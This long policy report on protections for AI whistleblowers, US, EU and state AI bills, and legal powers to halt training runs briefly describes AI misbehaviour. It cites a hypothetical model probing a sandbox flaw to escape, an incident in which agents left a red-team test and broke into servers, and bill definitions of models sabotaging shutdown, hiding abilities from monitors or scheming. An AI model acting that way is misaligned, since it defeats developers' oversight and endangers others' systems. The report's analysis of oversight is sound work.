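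The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, opened a reporting tool at the end of November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among the people who can use it. They can attach documents, write in any official EU language and remain anonymous. Officials can also ask an anonymous informant further questions through the tool's secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. A vague first message often becomes useful only after someone asks for dates and file names.

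The Commission opened its whistleblower tool for the AI Act eight months before legal protection began. The EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the Act only since 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). Until then, informants had to rely on encryption and confidentiality. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reports that the Commission acknowledged the gap.

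The directive comes closest to the rule of reporting first and publishing later. It protects people who go public after an authority has failed to take appropriate action in time, or because they reasonably believe that a breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. The authority normally has up to three months to respond, or six in justified cases. If the engineer at Corvane had reported on 3 March under this rule, the three-month deadline would have left her 27 days before the training run finished on 30 June. The six-month deadline would have expired in September, so to go public before the run finished she would have had to rely on the exception for imminent danger.

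### The bills in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Congress on 15 May 2025. It would protect a current or former employee or contractor who reports a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal an advanced model, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The informant needs only a reasonable belief that the problem exists, and the bill sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify.

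Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a whistleblower could report to a regulator, the attorney general, any member or committee of Congress, or a suitable person at the company. The list does not include journalists. If the company retaliated, she could get her job back, with double back pay and compensation, and she could not sign these rights away in a contract. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, from the Princeton research centre CITP, places the bill in a long line of industry-specific laws, including those for nuclear power and aviation.

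The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has support but has made little progress. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, describes a letter from 22 groups urging the responsible Senate committee to act on the bill. BillTrack50, which tracks legislation, lists the last action as the bill's referral to that committee on the day it was introduced.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons therefore proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues consider this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They also say the amendment extended protection to contractors, but the original bill already covered them. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by 15 October the full House had passed its version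 of the defence bill, while the Senate's version had passed the Armed Services Committee. The amendment still had to be included in the final text.

The third proposal, the Great American AI Act, is much broader but has weaker whistleblower protection. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it on 4 June 2026 as a discussion draft, not a formal bill, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. It would protect employees and contractors who report "a violation of federal AI law", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. It would not protect those who report dangers that break no law, whom Grassley's bill is meant to cover.

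The draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. It would leave laws of general application in place, so New York's whistleblower law would probably still apply, but SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic risk might not. Some California employees could then have less protection than before Congress acted.

Many observers doubted that the draft would pass the House, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. On 23 July the draft's authors and other members introduced part of it as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the act as a plan for audits and transparency reports. After the Hugging Face incident, Subramanyam wanted to add containment language to the bill.

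| Law or proposal | Position in late 2026 | Protects reports of a danger that breaks no law? | Covers contractors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Yes, for some staff and only for catastrophic risks | No |
| New York's general law | In force | Yes, for public health or safety | Yes |
| EU directive and AI Act | In force together since August | No, but suspected breaches count | Yes |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | In a Senate committee | Yes | Yes |
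| Defence bill amendment | Proposed | Yes | Yes |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | No | Yes |

### An employee who expects an escape

Suppose an engineer maintains the sandbox where her company tests how well a model can hack. She finds a flaw in the sandbox, and the logs show that the model has already probed it four times. She expects the model to escape during a test in two weeks, so she asks her managers to postpone it. They refuse. The model hasn't harmed anyone, and she doesn't know of any law the company has broken.

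Under SB 53, her job probably makes her a covered employee, but the danger is harder to establish. The law lists a model's escape from its developer's control as a danger, but she also needs reasonable cause to believe that the escape could lead to mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. The Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody and did little economic damage, so an employee who had predicted it would have fallen far short of that standard. She would need evidence that the model could do something much worse after escaping.

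Her better option is to read the company's safety framework. If the company has promised there to fix known containment flaws before testing, testing anyway breaks the promise and therefore the law, and she can report that without estimating casualties. If the company has made no such promise, she still has to argue that there is a risk of catastrophe.

Waiting for the escape might not help her either. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the risk of catastrophe is materially higher. A company might therefore have no duty to report an escape in which the model just broke into another firm's servers, in which case its silence would not be a violation she could report.

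In New York, an employee could report a danger to public health or safety without having to show that it was catastrophic. Her company might respond that a threat to someone else's computers doesn't endanger public health or safety.

In Europe she would have to describe the problem as a breach of the AI Act. The directive covers breaches that are very likely to happen as well as those that already have. The act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so she could argue that a hacking test in a sandbox with a known hole would breach that duty. An engineer in San Francisco could probably send the same report through the AI Office's tool. But the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, which may do little to protect her if a Californian employer fires her.

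Grassley's bill would suit her best. The flaw, the logs and the test date make the danger specific, and her managers' refusal is evidence that the company failed to respond. Her case would be weaker if she had gone to an agency before telling them, because the company could say it never had a chance to respond. She would still have to persuade a court that the danger was substantial, but not that 50 people might die. The Great American AI Act would protect her only if she could find a violation, such as the company breaking a promise in the framework that the draft would require large developers to publish and follow.

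None of these protections would postpone the test, and stopping it would take a separate legal power. Grassley's bill gives the Labor Department 180 days to decide a complaint before the employee can take it to court, so she might win her job back months after the model had escaped.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

*The Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three published an open letter on 8 October denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. OpenAI defended the dismissals the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

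OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). OpenAI didn't describe what any of the researchers had done.

The researchers gave three different accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, the evaluators the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Turner, Scorah and Koch report that OpenAI told Balesni he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring, and said he had removed sensitive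 details before sharing material. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which a company IT error had left available to her, and had reported it within minutes.

OpenAI may have good evidence that it can't publish without revealing more secrets. A company is also entitled to decide what its staff share with outsiders, even friendly ones. But OpenAI's single general explanation fits the three accounts poorly, since Wang's doesn't involve telling an outsider anything. Without the investigation's findings, readers can't tell which side is right. The researchers also said that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, an effect that doesn't depend on whether the dismissals were justified.

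The official response amounted to little more than the House Democrats' October letter to Sam Altman.

The dispute also exposes a gap in the law. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill would clearly protect Korbak if OpenAI fired him for telling METR too much, because METR is a private organisation, not a regulator, a member of Congress or a manager at OpenAI. A company could therefore hire an outside auditor, as promised in the White House accord, and still punish a researcher for being too candid with the auditor. Congress could close the gap by protecting disclosures to auditors, perhaps with limits on which secrets staff may share.

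### Who receives the report

Even an employee with full legal protection needs to reach someone who will act. LawAI finds that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives companies' incident reports but has no clear power to make the companies change anything. SB 53 also protects reports to a "federal authority", but no federal body has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

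The federal testing centre at the Commerce Department is the most obvious candidate to receive confidential reports, because its staff could understand a technical report. But officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story that ABC News ran on 8 November. The centre had no permanent head. Its director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why.

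Critics quoted in the story worry that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and the Great American AI Act would authorise ten times as much. Both sides could be right, since a bigger budget wouldn't make the centre more independent.

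The account of the new arrangement relies on two anonymous former officials, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about it. The account also covers the centre's testing work, not how it handles complaints. Still, an insider would have reason to hesitate to report a problem. The White House had just asked companies to police themselves, so a report that a signatory's safeguards had failed would embarrass the administration as well as the company. If officials then did nothing, the public couldn't know, because the centre no longer publishes even its routine findings.

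An insider therefore needs more than one place to report. Grassley's bill would protect a report to any member of Congress, including members of the opposition, whereas "federal authority" in SB 53 may not include Congress. An opposition member would be much more eager to pursue a report that embarrassed the administration. But without a majority, she usually couldn't issue a subpoena, and her opponents could easily dismiss the warning as partisan.

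## Rivalry with China and party politics

A warning that reaches Congress or the White House can still fail for two reasons that have little to do with whether it is true. Officials may worry that stopping AI development would help a rival such as China, and they may judge the warning by who gave it and who gains from it.

Partisan reactions took several days to appear after Coxon resigned. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that the first political response came from both parties, unlike the response to earlier warnings. He thinks the timing helped, because public opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026 and many voters were already angry with the industry. He adds that people can come to believe a claim through repetition, even if it is false. Coxon's large audience is therefore no reason to trust him more than the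 people who resigned before him.

### Trump's "hoax" and Johnson's moratorium

On 13 September President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The next day he published six posts on the subject, drawing on both party politics and the rivalry with China. According to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax "even wilder" than the investigation into his links with Russia, and labelled the technology's opponents "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) quotes his claim that there was a conspiracy against AI and data centres, and that "the only one that is happy about it is China".

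Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He added that the government already had great power over these companies, and that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. His point about power had some basis. His administration had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models and, according to VandeHei, had asked companies to pause their cryptography research. A president's public scorn for a warning therefore does not reliably predict what his officials will do in private.

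Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, argued mainly that America had to stay ahead of China. He thought fears of human extinction were overstated, and said that companies could slow down if they wanted to. But he said the country could not have a moratorium, "because then we will lose our edge to China", as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported. This is a little odd, because a voluntary slowdown would reduce America's lead as much as a compulsory one of the same length. Johnson may have expected companies to slow down only briefly, or trusted them to know when it was safe to. The companies themselves complained that competition stopped any of them from slowing down alone.

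The cryptography case suggests that rivalry can also lead officials to take a warning more seriously. Officials feared that China might steal the research, so pausing it looked like a way to protect the American lead. Officials in Washington will probably be more receptive to an insider who reports that a foreign government could easily steal a model's weights than to one who reports that the model deceives its developers.

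### Judging the messenger

*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, attributed the alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. He and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September backlash was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, connected with the elections and the growing threat from open-source AI. In an earlier post quoted by 404 Media, Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was frightening people into passing rules that would suit it and hurt start-ups.

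Sacks's explanation is hard to reconcile with Trump's. If strict regulation would bankrupt the big AI companies, they can't be asking for it in order to crush their smaller competitors. Milder regulation might still favour them, but critics would then need to say which kind they mean.

Conservative websites looked into Coxon's connections. Two days after he resigned, Bolt (2026), in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, wrote in Townhall that the story had become "a lot more complicated". The article's keywords included "Democrat Party" and "AI fearmongering". Pinsker (2026), in *Welcome to the Age of Psyops*, applied the "psyop" label to AI doomerism too. Later in the month, Pirate Wires said that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many AI safety advocates, had been booking Coxon's interviews. This account comes from a repost on the forum Free Republic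 by SmokingJoe (2026), *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. Smith (2026), in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, took the bookings as proof that Coxon had misled people.

The claim rests on unnamed sources. If it is true, Coxon was not fully candid about his helpers, and it is fair to trust him less on that subject. Neither this nor the careful timing of his posts has any bearing on his colleagues' fears. On the question of who gains, Coxon said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he no longer profited from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

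The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made a better criticism. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he argues that Coxon believed AI was extremely dangerous before working at OpenAI or Anthropic, though he accepts that Coxon's fear is heartfelt. If Goertzel is right, the resignation is weaker evidence than it looked, because Coxon might have left regardless of what he saw. It would be stronger evidence if he had joined without worries, since something he saw there would then probably have caused his alarm.

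Anthropic, which Coxon had quit in protest, was also a political target. It had quarrelled with the Pentagon over the terms for military use of its models. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth demanded access for every lawful purpose and mocked the company's "defective altruism", a pun on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with many followers in AI safety. Anthropic sued after the government blacklisted it, calling the decision a "pretextual form of retaliation", according to Fox News, which also described the company's links with Democrats. When Sacks attacked Anthropic, Reid Hoffman, one of the Democratic Party's biggest donors, publicly defended it, which probably made its staff sound more partisan to Republicans. In September Trump accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel".

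Democrats gave Republicans some reason to suspect an electoral motive. Common Dreams reported that Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate nominee in Michigan, raised Coxon's resignation within weeks of the vote and said that restraining the AI companies was among the "defining political questions of our time".

Opponents of the warnings also had organised support. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found that more than 80 influencers had probably been paid to share articles favourable to the AI industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group with connections to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Model Republic isn't neutral either, since it has ties to the Midas Project, one of the groups behind the OpenAI Files. Paid publicity does not in itself discredit either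 side's arguments.

### Agreement across the parties

Several bills had support from both parties, including those from Obernolte and Trahan and from Hawley and Blumenthal. Ted Lieu also worked with a Republican, Nathaniel Moran, on his "kill switch" bill. Thune was still working with Klobuchar the day after Trump's posts.

Some Republicans also rejected the President's word "hoax", including Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, though he was retiring and had no primary voters to fear. Tillis still wanted the industry to begin by regulating itself, with Congress perhaps turning some of its rules into law. Hawley approved of the administration's informal testing but wanted a firmer process. Rejecting the "hoax" argument therefore did not necessarily mean supporting an order to halt. According to Roll Call, several senators said their party did not discuss AI regulation in any depth at its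 policy lunch on 15 September.

That same day, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump White House adviser, appeared on the same stage in Washington. The Future of Life Institute had organised the event around 33 principles, including that humans must remain in charge of AI, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Both men wanted tougher restrictions and attacked the power of the technology companies. But *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reported that they disagreed completely about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before regulating at home.

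### What voters think

Voters were less divided than politicians. The table combines two polls. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September. *Trump and AI* (2026) is an online poll of 1,007 likely voters from the two days after Trump's posts.

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
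|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | About three-quarters | About half | Ortutay and Sanders |
| Their own party is better equipped to handle AI | About half | About half | Ortutay and Sanders |
| Safety matters more than innovation in AI | 80% | 73% | *Trump and AI* |
| Approve of Trump as president | 4% | 77% | *Trump and AI* |
| Approve of Trump's AI policy | 4% | 40% | *Trump and AI* |

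Trump's AI policy was far less popular with Republicans than Trump himself was (last two rows), mainly because 42% of them were unsure about the policy. A partisan message may not have reached them yet, or may not have persuaded them. In the first poll, about 8 in 10 adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. Republicans placed more importance on this competition than Democrats did.

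Neither party had a clear advantage on the issue. Republicans had a small lead in a New York Times/Siena poll, according to Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026), but about 4 in 10 adults in the Associated Press-NORC poll trusted neither party. In October, Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos finding that most voters wanted new regulations.

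These polls make it hard to blame inaction on public opinion. But people give up nothing by telling a pollster that safety matters more than innovation, and the question left out China and the effects of a halt on jobs and share prices. Politicians hear from people who care a great deal about those things.

### The race as a choice between two countries

An example with invented numbers shows when a warning should change a government's decision about racing. Countries A and B each choose whether to race or pause. If only one races, it gains a lead worth 10 and the other loses 10. If both race, neither gets ahead. If at least one races, there is a 10% chance that AI escapes human control and damages both equally.

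Suppose first that the damage would be 50, so the expected loss is 5. Each cell gives A's result and then B's.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −15, 5 |
| A races | 5, −15 | −5, −5 |

Whatever B does, A does better by racing, because it gets 5 rather than 0 if B pauses and −5 rather than −15 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and lose 5, although both would have preferred a joint pause. Johnson described this situation, and he was right that pausing alone would be a mistake in it.

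Now suppose insiders convince both governments that the damage would be 200, which makes the expected loss 20.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −30, −10 |
| A races | −10, −30 | −20, −20 |

If B pauses, A should now pause too, because it would lose 10 by racing. But if B races, A still does better by racing (−20) than by pausing (−30). The warning has made a joint pause stable, because neither country would gain by breaking it, but it hasn't given A a reason to pause alone.

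A's choice then depends on *q*, the probability it gives to B pausing. Let *V* be the value of the lead and *E* the expected loss. Pausing is worth −(1 − *q*)(*V* + *E*) to A and racing is worth *qV* − *E*, so pausing is better when

*q* > *V* / *E*

With a lead worth 10 and an expected loss of 20, A needs to be more than 50% confident that B will pause. If the expected loss rises to 100, the threshold falls to 10%. If the expected loss is only 5, even certainty would not be enough.

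A warning about loss of control weakens the case for racing most when it also lowers *V*, the value of winning. The claim "Whoever wins AI, wins" assumes that the winner can control what it has built. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence suggests that the first country to build it might be unable to control it, and so might gain nothing by being first.

The same warning can strengthen the case for racing if officials mainly learn from it how powerful AI will be. Coxon's prediction that AI would soon "hack anything" might persuade a general that the lead is worth 50. If the expected loss is 20, America would then keep racing even if China were sure to pause. A government that thinks its own developers are more careful than its rival's has another reason to race. Amodei's essay encouraged that view by calling for a slower pace while warning that a Chinese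 lead would pose a "grave danger" to the world.

The example also assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If each added its own 10% risk, then at the higher level of damage A would lose about 40 if both raced and 30 if it paused alone. A should then pause regardless of what B does. Separate risks describe accidents better, since each company running poorly monitored agents adds another chance for some to escape. The original assumption is more accurate if the danger comes from reaching a certain level of capability, which the remaining racer would reach anyway.

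Chinese developers may also depend on American models for some of their progress. In September American security agencies accused them of extracting capabilities from American models, an accusation China's Commerce Ministry called groundless. If Chinese companies depend on copying, an American pause would slow them down too. But by some measures their models were already as capable as American ones, so the United States might lose its lead even in a short pause.

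### How China received the warnings

American insiders can tell their government a lot about *E* and *V* but very little about *q*, which depends on Beijing. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, answered a question about Amodei's essay by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). Martindale's reading of the Chinese reaction as a dismissal of the safety concerns is too simple, because Guo also called on all parties to work together on AI and was responding to an essay in which Amodei argued for continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, objected more bluntly, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook".

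China's security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in an article that AI endangered national security and that foreign powers could use it to threaten social order. He singled out Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model for their hacking abilities, and wanted China to speed up work on a system for managing AI risks. He mostly feared what other countries might do with AI, so the Chinese government also sees AI risks in terms of international competition. An American warning about powerful models can give it another reason to catch up.

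Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. Her question is a problem for both Sanders and Bannon. A treaty would raise *q* through a promise that America would have to verify, while cutting off chips would raise it by making China less able to race. But cutting off chips would also give China less reason to sign a treaty.

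A public warning from inside a Chinese AI company could help, because it might show American officials that their counterparts had the same fears. But the best-known insider warnings of 2024 to 2026 all came from American companies, and a Chinese engineer who copied Coxon would risk much more. When the Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang warned colleagues about a dangerous new illness in December 2019, police reprimanded him for making false comments. The authorities withdrew the reprimand only after he died of Covid-19 and became a public hero. Chen calls AI the "main battleground" of global technological competition, so Chinese officials could easily treat a leak about a Chinese model as a betrayal of state secrets.

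A confidential report to Chinese officials might be more effective, since those officials say they want to manage the risks and may have more power than American agencies to stop a company. But the United States would probably learn of the report only from its own spies or if Beijing chose to disclose it.

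## Legal powers to stop a training run

If an insider convinced officials today that a model in training was dangerous, no EU, California or US federal law would clearly let them order its developer to stop. They could demand records, punish false statements and, in the EU, keep the finished model off the market. Several bills in Congress would give officials more power, but none had passed by early December 2026.

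### The European Commission

The European Commission has the strongest written powers. It enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that break them. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the Commission if they suspect a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. An insider with good technical evidence could therefore try to convince the scientists first.

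The Commission can then demand documents and evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the company to reduce that risk. It can also ask the company to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a company that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

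It is doubtful whether the Commission's powers under the EU AI Act extend to training. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its strongest measures only take a model off the market. But developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass a certain computing threshold, which can be before training ends. The Commission could probably ask questions about an unfinished model. An order to stop training would likely lead to a lawsuit, and an American company could obey a ban on European sales while continuing to train in the United States.

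### California and New York

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act gives an official the power to halt training. SB 53 mostly gives the state information. Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which a company spending billions on a model might simply pay. The RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for reporting an incident. Three state frameworks, including an Illinois bill, contain incident reporting, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*.

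If a developer had broken its own published safety framework, California's attorney general could ask a court for an injunction under the state's general law against unfair competition, which covers unlawful business practices. But a judge might well order the company only to keep its promise or correct a false statement, and see no reason to stop the training run.

### Federal powers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has demanded records from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it has used its consumer-protection powers to make companies destroy models. In 2021, the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition algorithms it had developed using customers' photos. But that remedy addressed the misuse of those photos. The FTC would find it much harder to justify stopping a training run if the company had obtained its data lawfully and told the truth about its model.

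Export controls have already taken a frontier model out of use. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed them on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic said the department acted after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

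The Amazon researchers weren't Anthropic insiders, but their report appears to have triggered the action, and it described a specific flaw that others could check. Similar export controls might also disrupt training. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, so an order could keep many foreign researchers from working on an unfinished model. However, their American colleagues could continue, and a court might ask whether the department was really controlling exports.

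The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the president broad powers that are poorly suited to stopping a training run. It allows the president to block transactions that involve a foreign interest, but only to deal with a threat that comes largely from abroad. The theft of a model's weights by China would fit that description much better than an American model that deceives its American developer.

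The Defense Production Act lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the president uses it to close rival AI projects. The Biden administration used it on AI developers only to require reports on large training runs, under an order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. In theory, a president could use it to move a company's computers to other work. But the act is meant to secure production, so a court may doubt that Congress intended it to be used to stop production. Congress also has to renew most of the act periodically.

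A federal judge can issue a temporary order within hours. If the judge issues it without hearing the company, it can normally last up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it. But the government first needs a legal claim. Even a judge who believes a model is dangerous has to find that its developer has broken a law or is about to break one.

### The bills in Congress

The duty of care in the unpublished Senate draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar might let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). If the government blocked a model's release, the company could challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The talks stalled before negotiators settled how much power the government would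 have.

The more detailed *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model after a "covered incident". Such incidents include a model sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its abilities or intentions from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend, even if nobody was hurt. The company would have to preserve the model's weights. It could ask the department to reconsider or go to a federal appeals court, but asking the department wouldn't suspend the order. Defying the order could cost the company $20 million a day.

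Even so, the bill would do little about training. It applies to companies that already offer their technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, so an unreleased model seems to fall outside it. It also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to find a model's flaws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model.

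The bill may therefore not cover the incident that drew attention to it. A lawyer could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, which may explain the poor fit. The incident probably hastened the bill without shaping its wording.

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act comes closest to giving the government power over training. According to BillTrack50, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict the development or deployment of models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines such a risk as a "present or impending" risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. A company counts as a frontier developer once it has started training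 a large enough model. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive incident reports, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

The act would also stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers, as PolicyRisk notes. On 19 November Trahan published a summary in which the act would instead let states keep stricter laws, but Broadband Breakfast found no revised bill that matched it.

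The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a U.S. Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. It defines "scheming behavior" as deceiving human designers or operators. Developers would have to take part and couldn't deploy their models if they refused, so the bill would give the department more power over release than over training.

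Mark Warner tried to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The bill's failure is therefore weak evidence of how many senators would have voted for it.

| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | At what stage | For how long | Status in early December 2026 |
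|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | Federal government | A model judged unsafe | Release | Undecided | Not introduced |
| Lieu–Moran | Homeland Security | A covered incident that has happened | Use after release | No fixed limit | In a House committee |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Energy Department | Refusal to take part in testing | Deployment | Until the developer takes part | Awaiting a vote |
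| Obernolte–Trahan | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Development and deployment | Emergency order, open to review | In House committees |
| Amodei's plan | Federal government | Unacceptable risk to the public | Training, internal use and release | Not specified | Outline only |

Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair on 18 November, wants his bill passed before the new Congress meets in January. Otherwise it will lapse and he will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, which should help, but a political scientist quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so supporters would need many Republican votes.

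### Amodei's November plan

Dario Amodei said in June that the government should be able to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). But under a confidential draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress, the government could block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. Safety advocates complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic agreed to revise it, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

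The plan that Amodei published on 30 November goes much further. It has five parts:

1. Developers would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and the government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
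3. Every frontier developer would have to admit the outside evaluators that Amodei had proposed in September.
4. A much more capable model would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before helping to build its successors.
5. The law would limit how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes this as blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security.

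The first part could greatly help insiders, because it would create a written record at the start of a training run. An employee who later saw a worrying result could show which claim in that record it contradicted, as Galatis did with Millstone's licence documents.

But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The plan would let the government stop one dangerous run while the industry continued. "Unacceptable" is vague, which is presumably why Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for applying it.

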